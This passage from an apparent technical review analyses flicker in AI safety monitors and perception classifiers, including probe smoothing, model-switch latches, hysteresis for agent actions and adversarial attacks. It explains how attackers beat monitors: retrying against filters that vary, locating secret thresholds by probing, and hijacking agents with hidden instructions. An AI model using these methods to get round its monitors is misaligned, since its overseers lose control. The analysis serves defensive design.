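The second version of *Bistable by Construction* corrects three further errors. The timings came from a simple loop that requested one tool call per turn, not from Claude Code's logging feature as the first version stated. The correlation of 0.53 between the two monitors' tipping points arose only because both depend on the error rate, and it fell to −0.007 once Modgil controlled for that. The first abstract also claimed that real coding agents work fast enough to keep the alarm on constantly, which holds only for the loop that Modgil timed. A companion paper found that a commercial-grade agent with leading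 models acted more slowly, and in its shorter sessions the number never reached its maximum. For such agents, a missed alarm may be a greater risk than a constant one.

No trigger recovered the moments when people would have stepped in. Modgil had human labels for only one run, and the triggers matched two of its nine agreed moments. Both matches came from a trigger that fired so often that it would hit some moments by chance. In the earlier study, three trained people agreed on the moments barely more than chance would predict, scoring 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One run with such uncertain labels is not enough to judge a trigger's timing.

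An engineer therefore has to decide whether evidence should fade with time or with steps. Fading with time suits quantities that change while the agent waits, such as the length of a queue, but not suspicion. If an agent makes a doubtful call and then waits ten minutes for a program to compile, a 150-second half-life removes 94% of the evidence, although the call is no less doubtful. Counting steps avoids this. If a monitor must use the clock, its designer needs a log of real intervals between steps before setting the half-life.

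### Averaging within an answer

Averaging scores makes more sense within a single message, because neighbouring tokens belong to the same sentence. Some monitors score an answer while the model is still writing it. *PGuard* (2026) describes one that outputs risk scores with the text and lets the application decide whether to report a problem, interrupt the answer or steer it.

If one high score is enough to stop an answer, a false alarm is more likely to stop a longer answer. For example, if each token independently has a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of stopping by mistake. Lowering that to 0.05% would require a rate of one in two million per token. Real errors cluster, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why developers do not act on single tokens.

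*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic handles this. A probe on the model's internal state gives each token a logit. During training, the system averages the last 16 logits so that one odd token cannot flag a whole answer. In use, it takes an exponential average instead. The rule that matched the two kinds of average for the robot's camera gives an equivalent weight of 2/17, or about 0.12, for the newest token, and a lag of seven or eight tokens.

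Averaging logits protects less against a single extreme token than averaging scores would. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so one token can raise a 16-token average by at most about 0.06. Logits have no upper limit, so one that is 32 too high raises the average by 2, which can be enough to cross a threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the complete system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it act on its verdicts. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for its first system in 2025. The same paper lists 0.073% for a later version of the old design and 0.036% to 0.038% for two newer designs without the probe, so most of the improvement over 0.38% came from something other than smoothing. Because all of these figures include correct alarms, false alarms from the complete system made up at most 0.05% of queries.

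Cunningham and colleagues isolated the effect of smoothing better in a separate comparison. They trained the probe with and without the 16-token average and fixed the false-alarm rate at 0.1% on a public set of conversations. Smoothing improved detection, and so did giving more weight to the most suspicious tokens during training. Combining the two worked best.

The probe also passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that uses more compute, and a weighted average of the two logits decided the outcome, so the probe does not refuse anything by itself. When a score flickers around the first threshold, the system uses some extra computation but does not interrupt the user. The stronger probe in *D²-Monitor* has the same advantage. Google has also added probes to production versions of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

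*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) instead uses a probe that flags a conversation only when several segments support the verdict. It found that monitors which act on the highest token score often react to isolated keywords in harmless conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught a 35.55% larger share of harmful conversations than strong existing monitors did. However, that false-alarm rate is twenty times the share of queries that Anthropic's system flagged in total.

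The lag of seven or eight tokens matters for text shown to the user as the model writes it, since the user has already read those words. It need not matter for a tool call, because the system can wait until the monitor has scored the whole command before running it. *PGuard* can also save computation by reporting a score only once every few tokens. If an engineer keeps the same averaging weight but scores every eighth token, the lag grows from about 7.5 tokens to 60. The same problem arises with a half-life in seconds, except that here the lag is measured in tokens.

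### What users see when a classifier changes the model

Some services respond to a high score by moving the conversation to a weaker model. Anthropic does this for its Claude Fable models, the most capable it offers to the public. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers check every request, mainly for offensive hacking, biology with possible harmful uses, and some work on building advanced AI. If a classifier blocks a request, the service reruns it on an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it.

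The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, so the change is a latch that the user can reset. Without the latch, a borderline conversation could change model repeatedly, because the classifiers reread the earlier messages at every turn. If they flagged such a conversation at random in half of its turns, it would change model nine or ten times over 20 turns. A user who switches back may be moved to Opus again, and Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first. The checks also cover web pages, files and stored memory, so the cause may be text that the user never typed.

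The latch makes false alarms last longer. If each turn has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 0.1% of turns go to the weaker model without a latch. With a latch and users who never switch back, about 5% of 50-turn conversations end up on the weaker model, which answers about 2.5% of all turns. The clear notice is therefore part of the remedy, because users need to know that there is something to reset.

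Programmers who use Anthropic's API can have a similar hold, which Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* calls "sticky routing". After a conversation falls back, later requests that allow a fallback go straight to the second model for about an hour, which avoids paying for an attempt that the classifier would decline every time. Because the hold is timed, an agent that waits two hours for a person's approval may return to the first model and be declined again. Anthropic also warns that the routing is not guaranteed, so a program has to handle being sent to the first model at any time.

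After a switch, the fallback model must process the whole conversation from the start, for which Anthropic gives a credit. It can't read some models' stored reasoning, so the service drops that reasoning. Both effects favour staying with the current model, just as switching costs favour staying put in Dixit's model of firms.

The rules also differ by subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a flagged biology question moves a conversation from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, but Opus 5 does not switch models for biology questions. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can then edit the message or choose another model.

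Anthropic describes a safety margin in its biology classifier, which deliberately blocks some content that is very likely harmless. Such a margin makes dangerous mistakes rarer, but it does not reduce flicker because it only moves the threshold.

OpenAI's services use several of the same remedies. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that send high-risk traffic in Codex, the company's programming agent, to a model with weaker hacking skills. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a third outcome between allowing and refusing, in which the answer waits while another automated check runs. In the strictest response, described in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may withdraw access for seven days if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. A customer who thinks this is a mistake can appeal. Customers can limit the loss to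 one user by giving each user a separate identifier. Otherwise, one user's activity can shut out the whole organisation.

Little research covers how wrong switches harm people. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined health questions at the launch of Fable 5. They point out that audits of medical language models check for unsafe answers but not for harmless questions that go unanswered.

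### A threshold that rose with the load

The remedies so far assume that the designer sets a fixed threshold. Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026, *Autonomous Topology Mutation*) built a system that computes its own threshold. It monitors teams of language-model agents and starts splitting an overloaded agent into two specialists when an index exceeds the threshold for three steps in a row. The index combines six signals, including the length of the agent's queue, its tool errors and the variety of its work.

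The first version set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all index values so far and recalculated it at every step. The threshold never triggered, however high the load rose, because the overload raised it too. In the test run, the overload began at step 38. If it had stayed at one level, 3 of the 40 values by step 40, or 7.5%, would have been overloaded. The 95th percentile would then have equalled the overloaded value, so a third breach in a row could not have happened. In the long run, only about one value in twenty can lie above such a threshold, whatever the load.

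Sidik and colleagues fixed this by calculating the threshold from the first 20 steps and freezing it. In the next test, the trigger fired at step 41. If values are independent under normal load, three breaches in a row of a frozen 95th-percentile threshold would cause a false alarm about every 8,400 steps. But 20 values give only a rough estimate of a 95th percentile, and a quiet first 20 steps would set the threshold too low for ordinary work. The threshold also goes out of date when the agent's normal duties change, so someone has to decide when to measure again.

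Before switching to the new team, the system runs it on five tasks in parallel with the old agent, whose answers users continue to receive. If the new team does worse, the system keeps the old agent and waits at least five minutes before trying again. The wait doubles after each further failure, up to an hour. If no split ever helps, this allows 27 attempts in a day, compared with 288 for a fixed five-minute wait. The evidence for the trigger is limited to that one logged run and a set of simulations, in which the trigger fired in 25% to 55% of runs. None of the reported experiments compares different waiting times.

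### Changing a learner's goals too often

A language model can also change the goals of another program. In *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt*, Li (2026) simulated a satellite that divides its bandwidth among 19 beams. One program learned how to divide the bandwidth by trial and error, guided by a reward that weighs speed against outages, fairness and other aims. A second program changed these weights when the traffic pattern changed.

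On unfamiliar traffic, weights that hardly changed gave 342.1 megabits per second. Weights tuned to each traffic pattern changed about every 198 steps and gave 103.3 on average, with very large differences between runs. Li explains that the learner estimates the future reward from each situation, and that every change of weights makes those estimates wrong.

Slowing the changes down did not help. When Li limited them to one every 1,000 steps and blended in each new set of weights gradually, the speed fell to 34.7, from 82.6 without the limit. One possible reason is that 1,000 steps is still very short in a training run of 500,000. Gradual blending also keeps the reward changing for longer. A minimum time between changes protects the learner only if the learner can finish adjusting within that time.

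A fine-tuned language model that chose the weights reached a speed of 45.3 on unfamiliar traffic, compared with 325.2 for a small neural network. Its weight for outages alternated between about 0.005 and 0.50. The language model changed the weights 9 or 10 times in a run, and the small network changed them 5 or 6 times. The number of changes can hardly explain a sevenfold difference in speed, so the size of each change, or bad weights, must have mattered too.

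Li concludes that changing weights harms the learner, however good the weights are, but the paper's results on familiar traffic are less clear. The small network changed the weights five times and reached 357.9, compared with 330.7 for fixed weights. With three runs each and standard deviations above 40, this gap could be chance, but it is not evidence that a few changes do harm.

Li recommends using the language model only to interpret the operator's wishes and leaving the numbers to the small network. Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026), in *From Intents to Actions*, propose a similar division for mobile phone networks. A fast controller may act in less than a millisecond, an optimiser adjusts it over hundreds of milliseconds or seconds, and a language model reviews the goals over seconds or minutes. They argue that this keeps the fast loop stable, which is consistent with Eslami and Yu's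 result that an agent's delay reduces the stability margin. Their tests used simulated networks.

### Matching the remedy to the action

A band suits actions that are repeated and easy to undo, such as choosing which agent handles a series of similar tasks. A wrong choice lasts a few steps and does little harm. Wong and colleagues proved a guarantee for this case that holds only if the score's error is limited, so the score has to measure one thing that changes gradually.

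A hysteresis band is dangerous for irreversible actions because it carries the mode over from one call to the next. Suppose a monitor blocks at 0.6 and allows again below 0.4. An agent reads a file, which scores 0.1, so the mode is "allow". It then asks to delete a customer's records, which scores 0.55. That score is inside the band, so the monitor allows the deletion because the harmless file read left the mode at "allow". An irreversible call needs a fresh decision based on its own score.

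A block on such a call should also persist for that action and its target until a person resets it. Otherwise, if the verdict on a borderline call varies and the monitor blocks it 90% of the time, an agent that tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through. The person's approval should cover one exact call, since a general approval would also persist and could let through later calls that should be blocked. OpenAI similarly advises developers doing sensitive security work to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval and to refuse them when no review is available.

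Designers can sometimes make an action reversible so that the agent interrupts people less often. If "delete" moves files to a folder that the system empties after a week, recovering from a wrong verdict takes a few minutes.

| Action | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write an answer | Average the scores of neighbouring tokens | Measured on real traffic, but as part of a larger system |
| Warn that an agent is in trouble | Edge trigger with hysteresis | 20 replayed runs and a live test; no match with human judgement |
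| Choose a model for a conversation | Hold the weaker model until a reset or a time limit | In commercial use |
| Reorganise a team of agents | Frozen threshold, three breaches, growing wait | One logged run and simulations |
| Delete, pay or send | Latched block and human approval | Official advice; the 65% figure is only a calculation |
| Change the permission rules | Delay permissive changes | Proposal only |

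The last row comes from Goujon (2026), *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a book that proposes a design for companies and reports no measurements. Changes that give agents more freedom would need two signatures and a minimum time since the last such change. Changes that restrict agents would take effect at once. This limits flicker in both directions, because someone must loosen a tightened rule before an operator can tighten it again in the same way. If a rule can be loosened at most once a day, it can change at most about twice a day.

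Goujon lets restrictions through immediately because refusing an action creates no new security risk. But a refusal can do damage in the middle of a job. Suppose a restriction takes effect when an agent has moved half of a company's accounts to a new database. The customers who own those accounts may be missing from the old system, and the agent no longer has permission to finish or reverse the move. A restriction on a job like this should still let the agent return to the last safe state, which the designer has to define before the job begins.

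## How an attacker can use flicker or its remedies

Noise moves a score whether or not anything depends on that frame, so much of it does no harm. An attacker can put every error where it does the most damage, so remedies that work well against noise may fail or even prolong the harm.

The attacker considered here can influence the classifier's input but can't change the software. For example, they might put a sticker on a road sign, shine a light at a camera, or hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read. They also know roughly where the threshold lies, since anyone can see when a robot stops. They may want to cause a wrong action, such as driving on with a person in the way, or to prevent any useful action, which security engineers call denial of service.

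A "white-box" attacker knows the system's full design, while a "black-box" attacker develops the attack on a similar public model and hopes it also works on the target. It can be hard to tell whether interference is deliberate. *PaniCar* studies how flashing emergency lights disturb car cameras, and such lights may belong to a parked ambulance or to somebody who wants to confuse passing cars.

### What each remedy exposes

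An attacker who keeps a score close to a single threshold can switch the decision with very small changes. Swings large enough to cross both thresholds also defeat hysteresis. *PaniCar* tested three public detectors on footage of a car filmed through a Tesla's front camera. Their confidence that it was a car was above 0.9 while the car's emergency lights were off, but repeatedly fell below 0.4 while the lights were on. In another recording, confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, in step with the flashes. The detectors were run on the footage afterwards, so the tests don't show how a Tesla would have driven.

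Suppose the delivery robot's score alternated at that rate between 0.9 and 0.35, spending equal time at each. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, the robot would change mode 2.6 times a second. An exponential average with w = 0.05 would end the flicker, but the average would stay between about 0.60 and 0.65, so with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 a robot that was driving would keep driving towards the person. Using w = 0.2 for rising scores only would stop the robot, but it would also let an attacker stop it with fewer false detections.

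A confirmation timer ignores any signal shorter than its duration. If the robot stops only after detecting a person in five consecutive frames, an attacker can keep it driving by hiding the person in every fifth frame. An attacker can also shift an average gradually, without any suspicious jump. A score that falls by 0.01 a frame goes from 0.9 to 0.3 in six seconds, although each step is smaller than the robot's ordinary noise. If a system learns what is normal from recent data, an attacker can raise the load gradually so that the threshold rises with it. Real overload had this effect in Sidik and colleagues' first design.

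A latch helps an attacker who wants to deny service. If it takes somebody five minutes to reset the robot, twelve false alarms an hour are enough to keep it out of use.

### Hiding an object and faking one

Tracking software running at 30 frames a second is commonly set to start a track after six frames with a detection and drop it after 60 frames without one. An early study, *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), pointed out that this setting strongly resists an attacker who only hides objects. An attack that hides an object in 98% of frames, independently, has just a 30% chance of hiding it for 60 frames in a row.

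The same timers help an attacker who shifts the detected box instead. The tracker treats the shift as movement and sends the track in the wrong direction. When the detections return to normal, the object may no longer match its old track. The false track can then last two seconds, while the real object does not get a new track for 0.2 seconds. In Jia and colleagues' tests on 20 recorded driving clips, interfering with three frames in a row worked nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the object worked at most 25% of the time. They altered the video digitally and did not test the attack physically.

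*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a fooled detector affects the whole car. The researchers filmed altered stop signs on a real road and fed the measured detection rates into a driving simulator. Five published attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25 to 35 miles an hour because it had always begun tracking the sign before it needed to brake. Attacks redesigned around the car's braking and tracking raised the violation rate by around 70%, presumably percentage points, since the earlier rate was zero.

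Some commercial cars remember signs for much longer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, showed signs to four production cars for one to three seconds, hid them, and waited up to a minute. Three of the cars still remembered the sign and forgot it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every opportunity the car has to read it. To fake a sign, it has to work only once. If an attack works with probability x at each of m independent opportunities, the chances of success are

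hiding: xᵐ  faking: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding works 3.1% of the time and faking works 96.9% of the time. The real gap between the two rates is probably smaller, because a pattern that fools the classifier in one frame is likely to fool it in the next.

The team also tested hiding attacks physically, on a rooftop car park at 5 miles an hour. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 never worked and two worked in all three runs. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may be a major reason for the failures. Their results do not fit this explanation well, since both successes were against a car with a memory for stop signs, while all six attacks on the one car without this memory failed.

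### Trying again

The formula for faking a sign also covers repeated attempts to get past a filter. If each try succeeds with probability q, independently, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each try independently has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 63% chance in a hundred. A filter whose verdict varies on identical text is especially vulnerable, because the attacker can resend the same request unchanged.

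Real attempts are not fully independent. The US standards agency NIST tests "agent hijacking", in which hidden instructions in an agent's reading material make it act against its user, and it advises measuring several attempts. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Two independent attempts at 57% would give 82%. Tasks probably differ, and an attack that fails on some of them fails however often it is repeated. Estimating the effect of retries from the average success rate therefore overstates it, but the defender can still fare badly. In a public competition that NIST helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

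### Recent attacks on tracking

An attacker can mislead a tracker even when every detection is correct. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, exploited trackers' common assumption that people move at a steady speed. If someone changes speed abruptly beside another pedestrian, the tracker can swap their identities and recorded movements. A car using the tracker may then predict that a person walking alongside it will step into its path, or that a person stepping into its path will walk alongside it.

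In simulation, the attack always worked against a simple tracker whose design the attacker knew, and the same movements worked 45% to 93% of the time against five others. In outdoor trials with people who moved by judgement alone, success across the six trackers ranged from 0% to 45%. Ordinary crossings without an attack also swapped identities in up to 20% of outdoor cases, so the attack's effect is smaller than its success rate. The driving trials used footage from a camera on a car's bonnet, and no car reacted to the swaps. Keeping an object's history when its label changes, one of the remedies for Tempe, does not help against these swaps.

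Errors that are consistent from frame to frame are hard to remove by smoothing. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern that shifts an object's estimated position consistently as the viewing angle changes. In a simulated case study, this caused needless braking. Built-in memory can also prolong an attack, as *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) found for trackers that carry a learned state from frame to frame. On public video, attacks cut HOTA, a percentage score for finding objects and keeping their identities, by up to about 30 points and increased identity switches more than tenfold. Physical interference with the sensors was only simulated.

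Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, attacked the detector but not the trackers by altering camera images in a driving simulator for 300 frames on each of seven maps. HOTA, a measure of tracking accuracy, fell from 53–56% to 15–17% with one detector and to 25–27% with another. In the worst case, there were almost nine times as many tracking errors as real objects. Using a single pattern for all frames did less damage, mostly making the detectors report birds or chairs, which a car that tracks only vehicles can discard.

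In simulated video from roadside cameras, *AdvSerial* (2026) reports that one detector lost the pedestrian for a median of about 11 frames in a row and a maximum of about 29. A tracker that waits 60 frames before dropping a track would keep the pedestrian's track through the longest gap, though its estimate of the person's position would get worse. Software that fills gaps of only a few frames would lose the person.

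### Defences and their limits

Independent sensors make some attacks harder, and the rule that combines the sensors determines which ones. Suppose an attacker can fool each of two sensors 30% of the time, independently.

| Rule | Attacker hides a person | Attacker causes a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if either sensor reports a person | 9% | 51% |
| Stop only if both do | 51% | 9% |

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that mirrors can create a plausible lidar object that the camera does not see. Cross-checks treat such disagreement as rare and suspicious, but a cautious car may still brake for the phantom object. *AD²* (2026) instead trains an attack detector on the consistency between overlapping cameras and from one moment to the next. Overlapping cameras can have the same weakness, so this check is less independent than one that uses a different kind of sensor.

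A retry limit caps n, the number of tries. At q = 1%, a limit of five tries keeps the attacker's chance of success below 5%. But an attacker with 100 accounts gets 500 tries and a 99% chance, so the limit should apply to the protected action as well as the account. A retry limit also lets an attacker lock out the rightful user by deliberately using up the tries.

The flip rate can serve as an alarm. Engineers should count how often the raw score crosses the threshold, because hysteresis and smoothing hide these crossings from the mode. The alarm doesn't need to establish intent, because slowing down is sensible whether flashing lights come from an ambulance or an attacker. But it cannot catch an attack that holds the score on the wrong side of the threshold, and irregular attacks can pass for ordinary noise. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*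 (2025) tested an alarm for attacks that delay one sensor's data relative to another's. For random delays, its AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.92 on one dataset and 0.88 on another. Constant delays were easier to detect.

Other signals can supplement the flip rate. *TRIM* (2026) monitors a lidar detector's internal activity over time, and it recognised missed objects better than a matching single-frame monitor. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a drop in confidence as the alarm for a car that steers itself within its lane. When confidence fell below a threshold, the car used the most confident of its last seven readings, planned more cautiously and braked. In simulation, this cut the sideways deviation from a deceptive road patch by 55% to 91%. Anyone who can lower the car's confidence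 can also make it brake, so the response needs to be safe even when it is triggered by mistake.

Steadying the score is better still. In *PaniCar*, combining a filter that removes flare with retraining raised the lowest confidence of two detectors by 0.33 and narrowed their swings in confidence by the same amount. The three trackers tested in the paper did not compensate for the lost detections.

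Some bounds hold whatever the attacker does to the input, such as the 2.5-second minimum cycle for hysteresis on an average with w = 0.05. Wong and colleagues' guarantee for a plain band can fail, because an attacker can push the error past its limit. Engineers must also plan for the worst pattern of changes, because an attacker may be able to time them. For the creep and cruise steering modes, the 11.5-second requirement then applies, instead of the 5.5 seconds that are usually enough for random changes. None of these bounds prevents a single wrong decision that lasts.

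### Secret and random thresholds

Keeping the threshold secret gives only brief protection if the attacker can control a score and see the result. Each result can halve the range in which the threshold may lie, so seven results can locate it to within 0.01. Hiding the whole model is more useful. The attack on trackers worked less often when the attacker didn't know the tracker's design. Most sign attacks failed against commercial cars, but two worked every time without access to the car's software.

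A threshold that changes at random for each request can help an attacker who can retry. Suppose a filter blocks requests that score at or above a threshold, which it picks uniformly at random between 0.5 and 0.7. A request that scores 0.65 gets through 25% of the time, so the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 94%. A fixed threshold of 0.6 would block all ten. Assigning each user one random threshold and keeping it fixed removes this weakness, although users can still search for their threshold.

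In a control loop, a random threshold acts as extra noise. If the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6 and the score averages 0.5, shifting both thresholds at random in every frame, by as much as the score's own noise, raises the flip rate from 0.23 to about 0.8 per second. Randomness helps most against an attacker who gets one try and cannot see the outcome, such as someone who alters a sign and leaves, because that person has to push the score well past the likely threshold to be confident of success. For a filter that anyone can query repeatedly, a fixed threshold of 0.5 would block the request that scored 0.65 every time, but it would also cause more false alarms.
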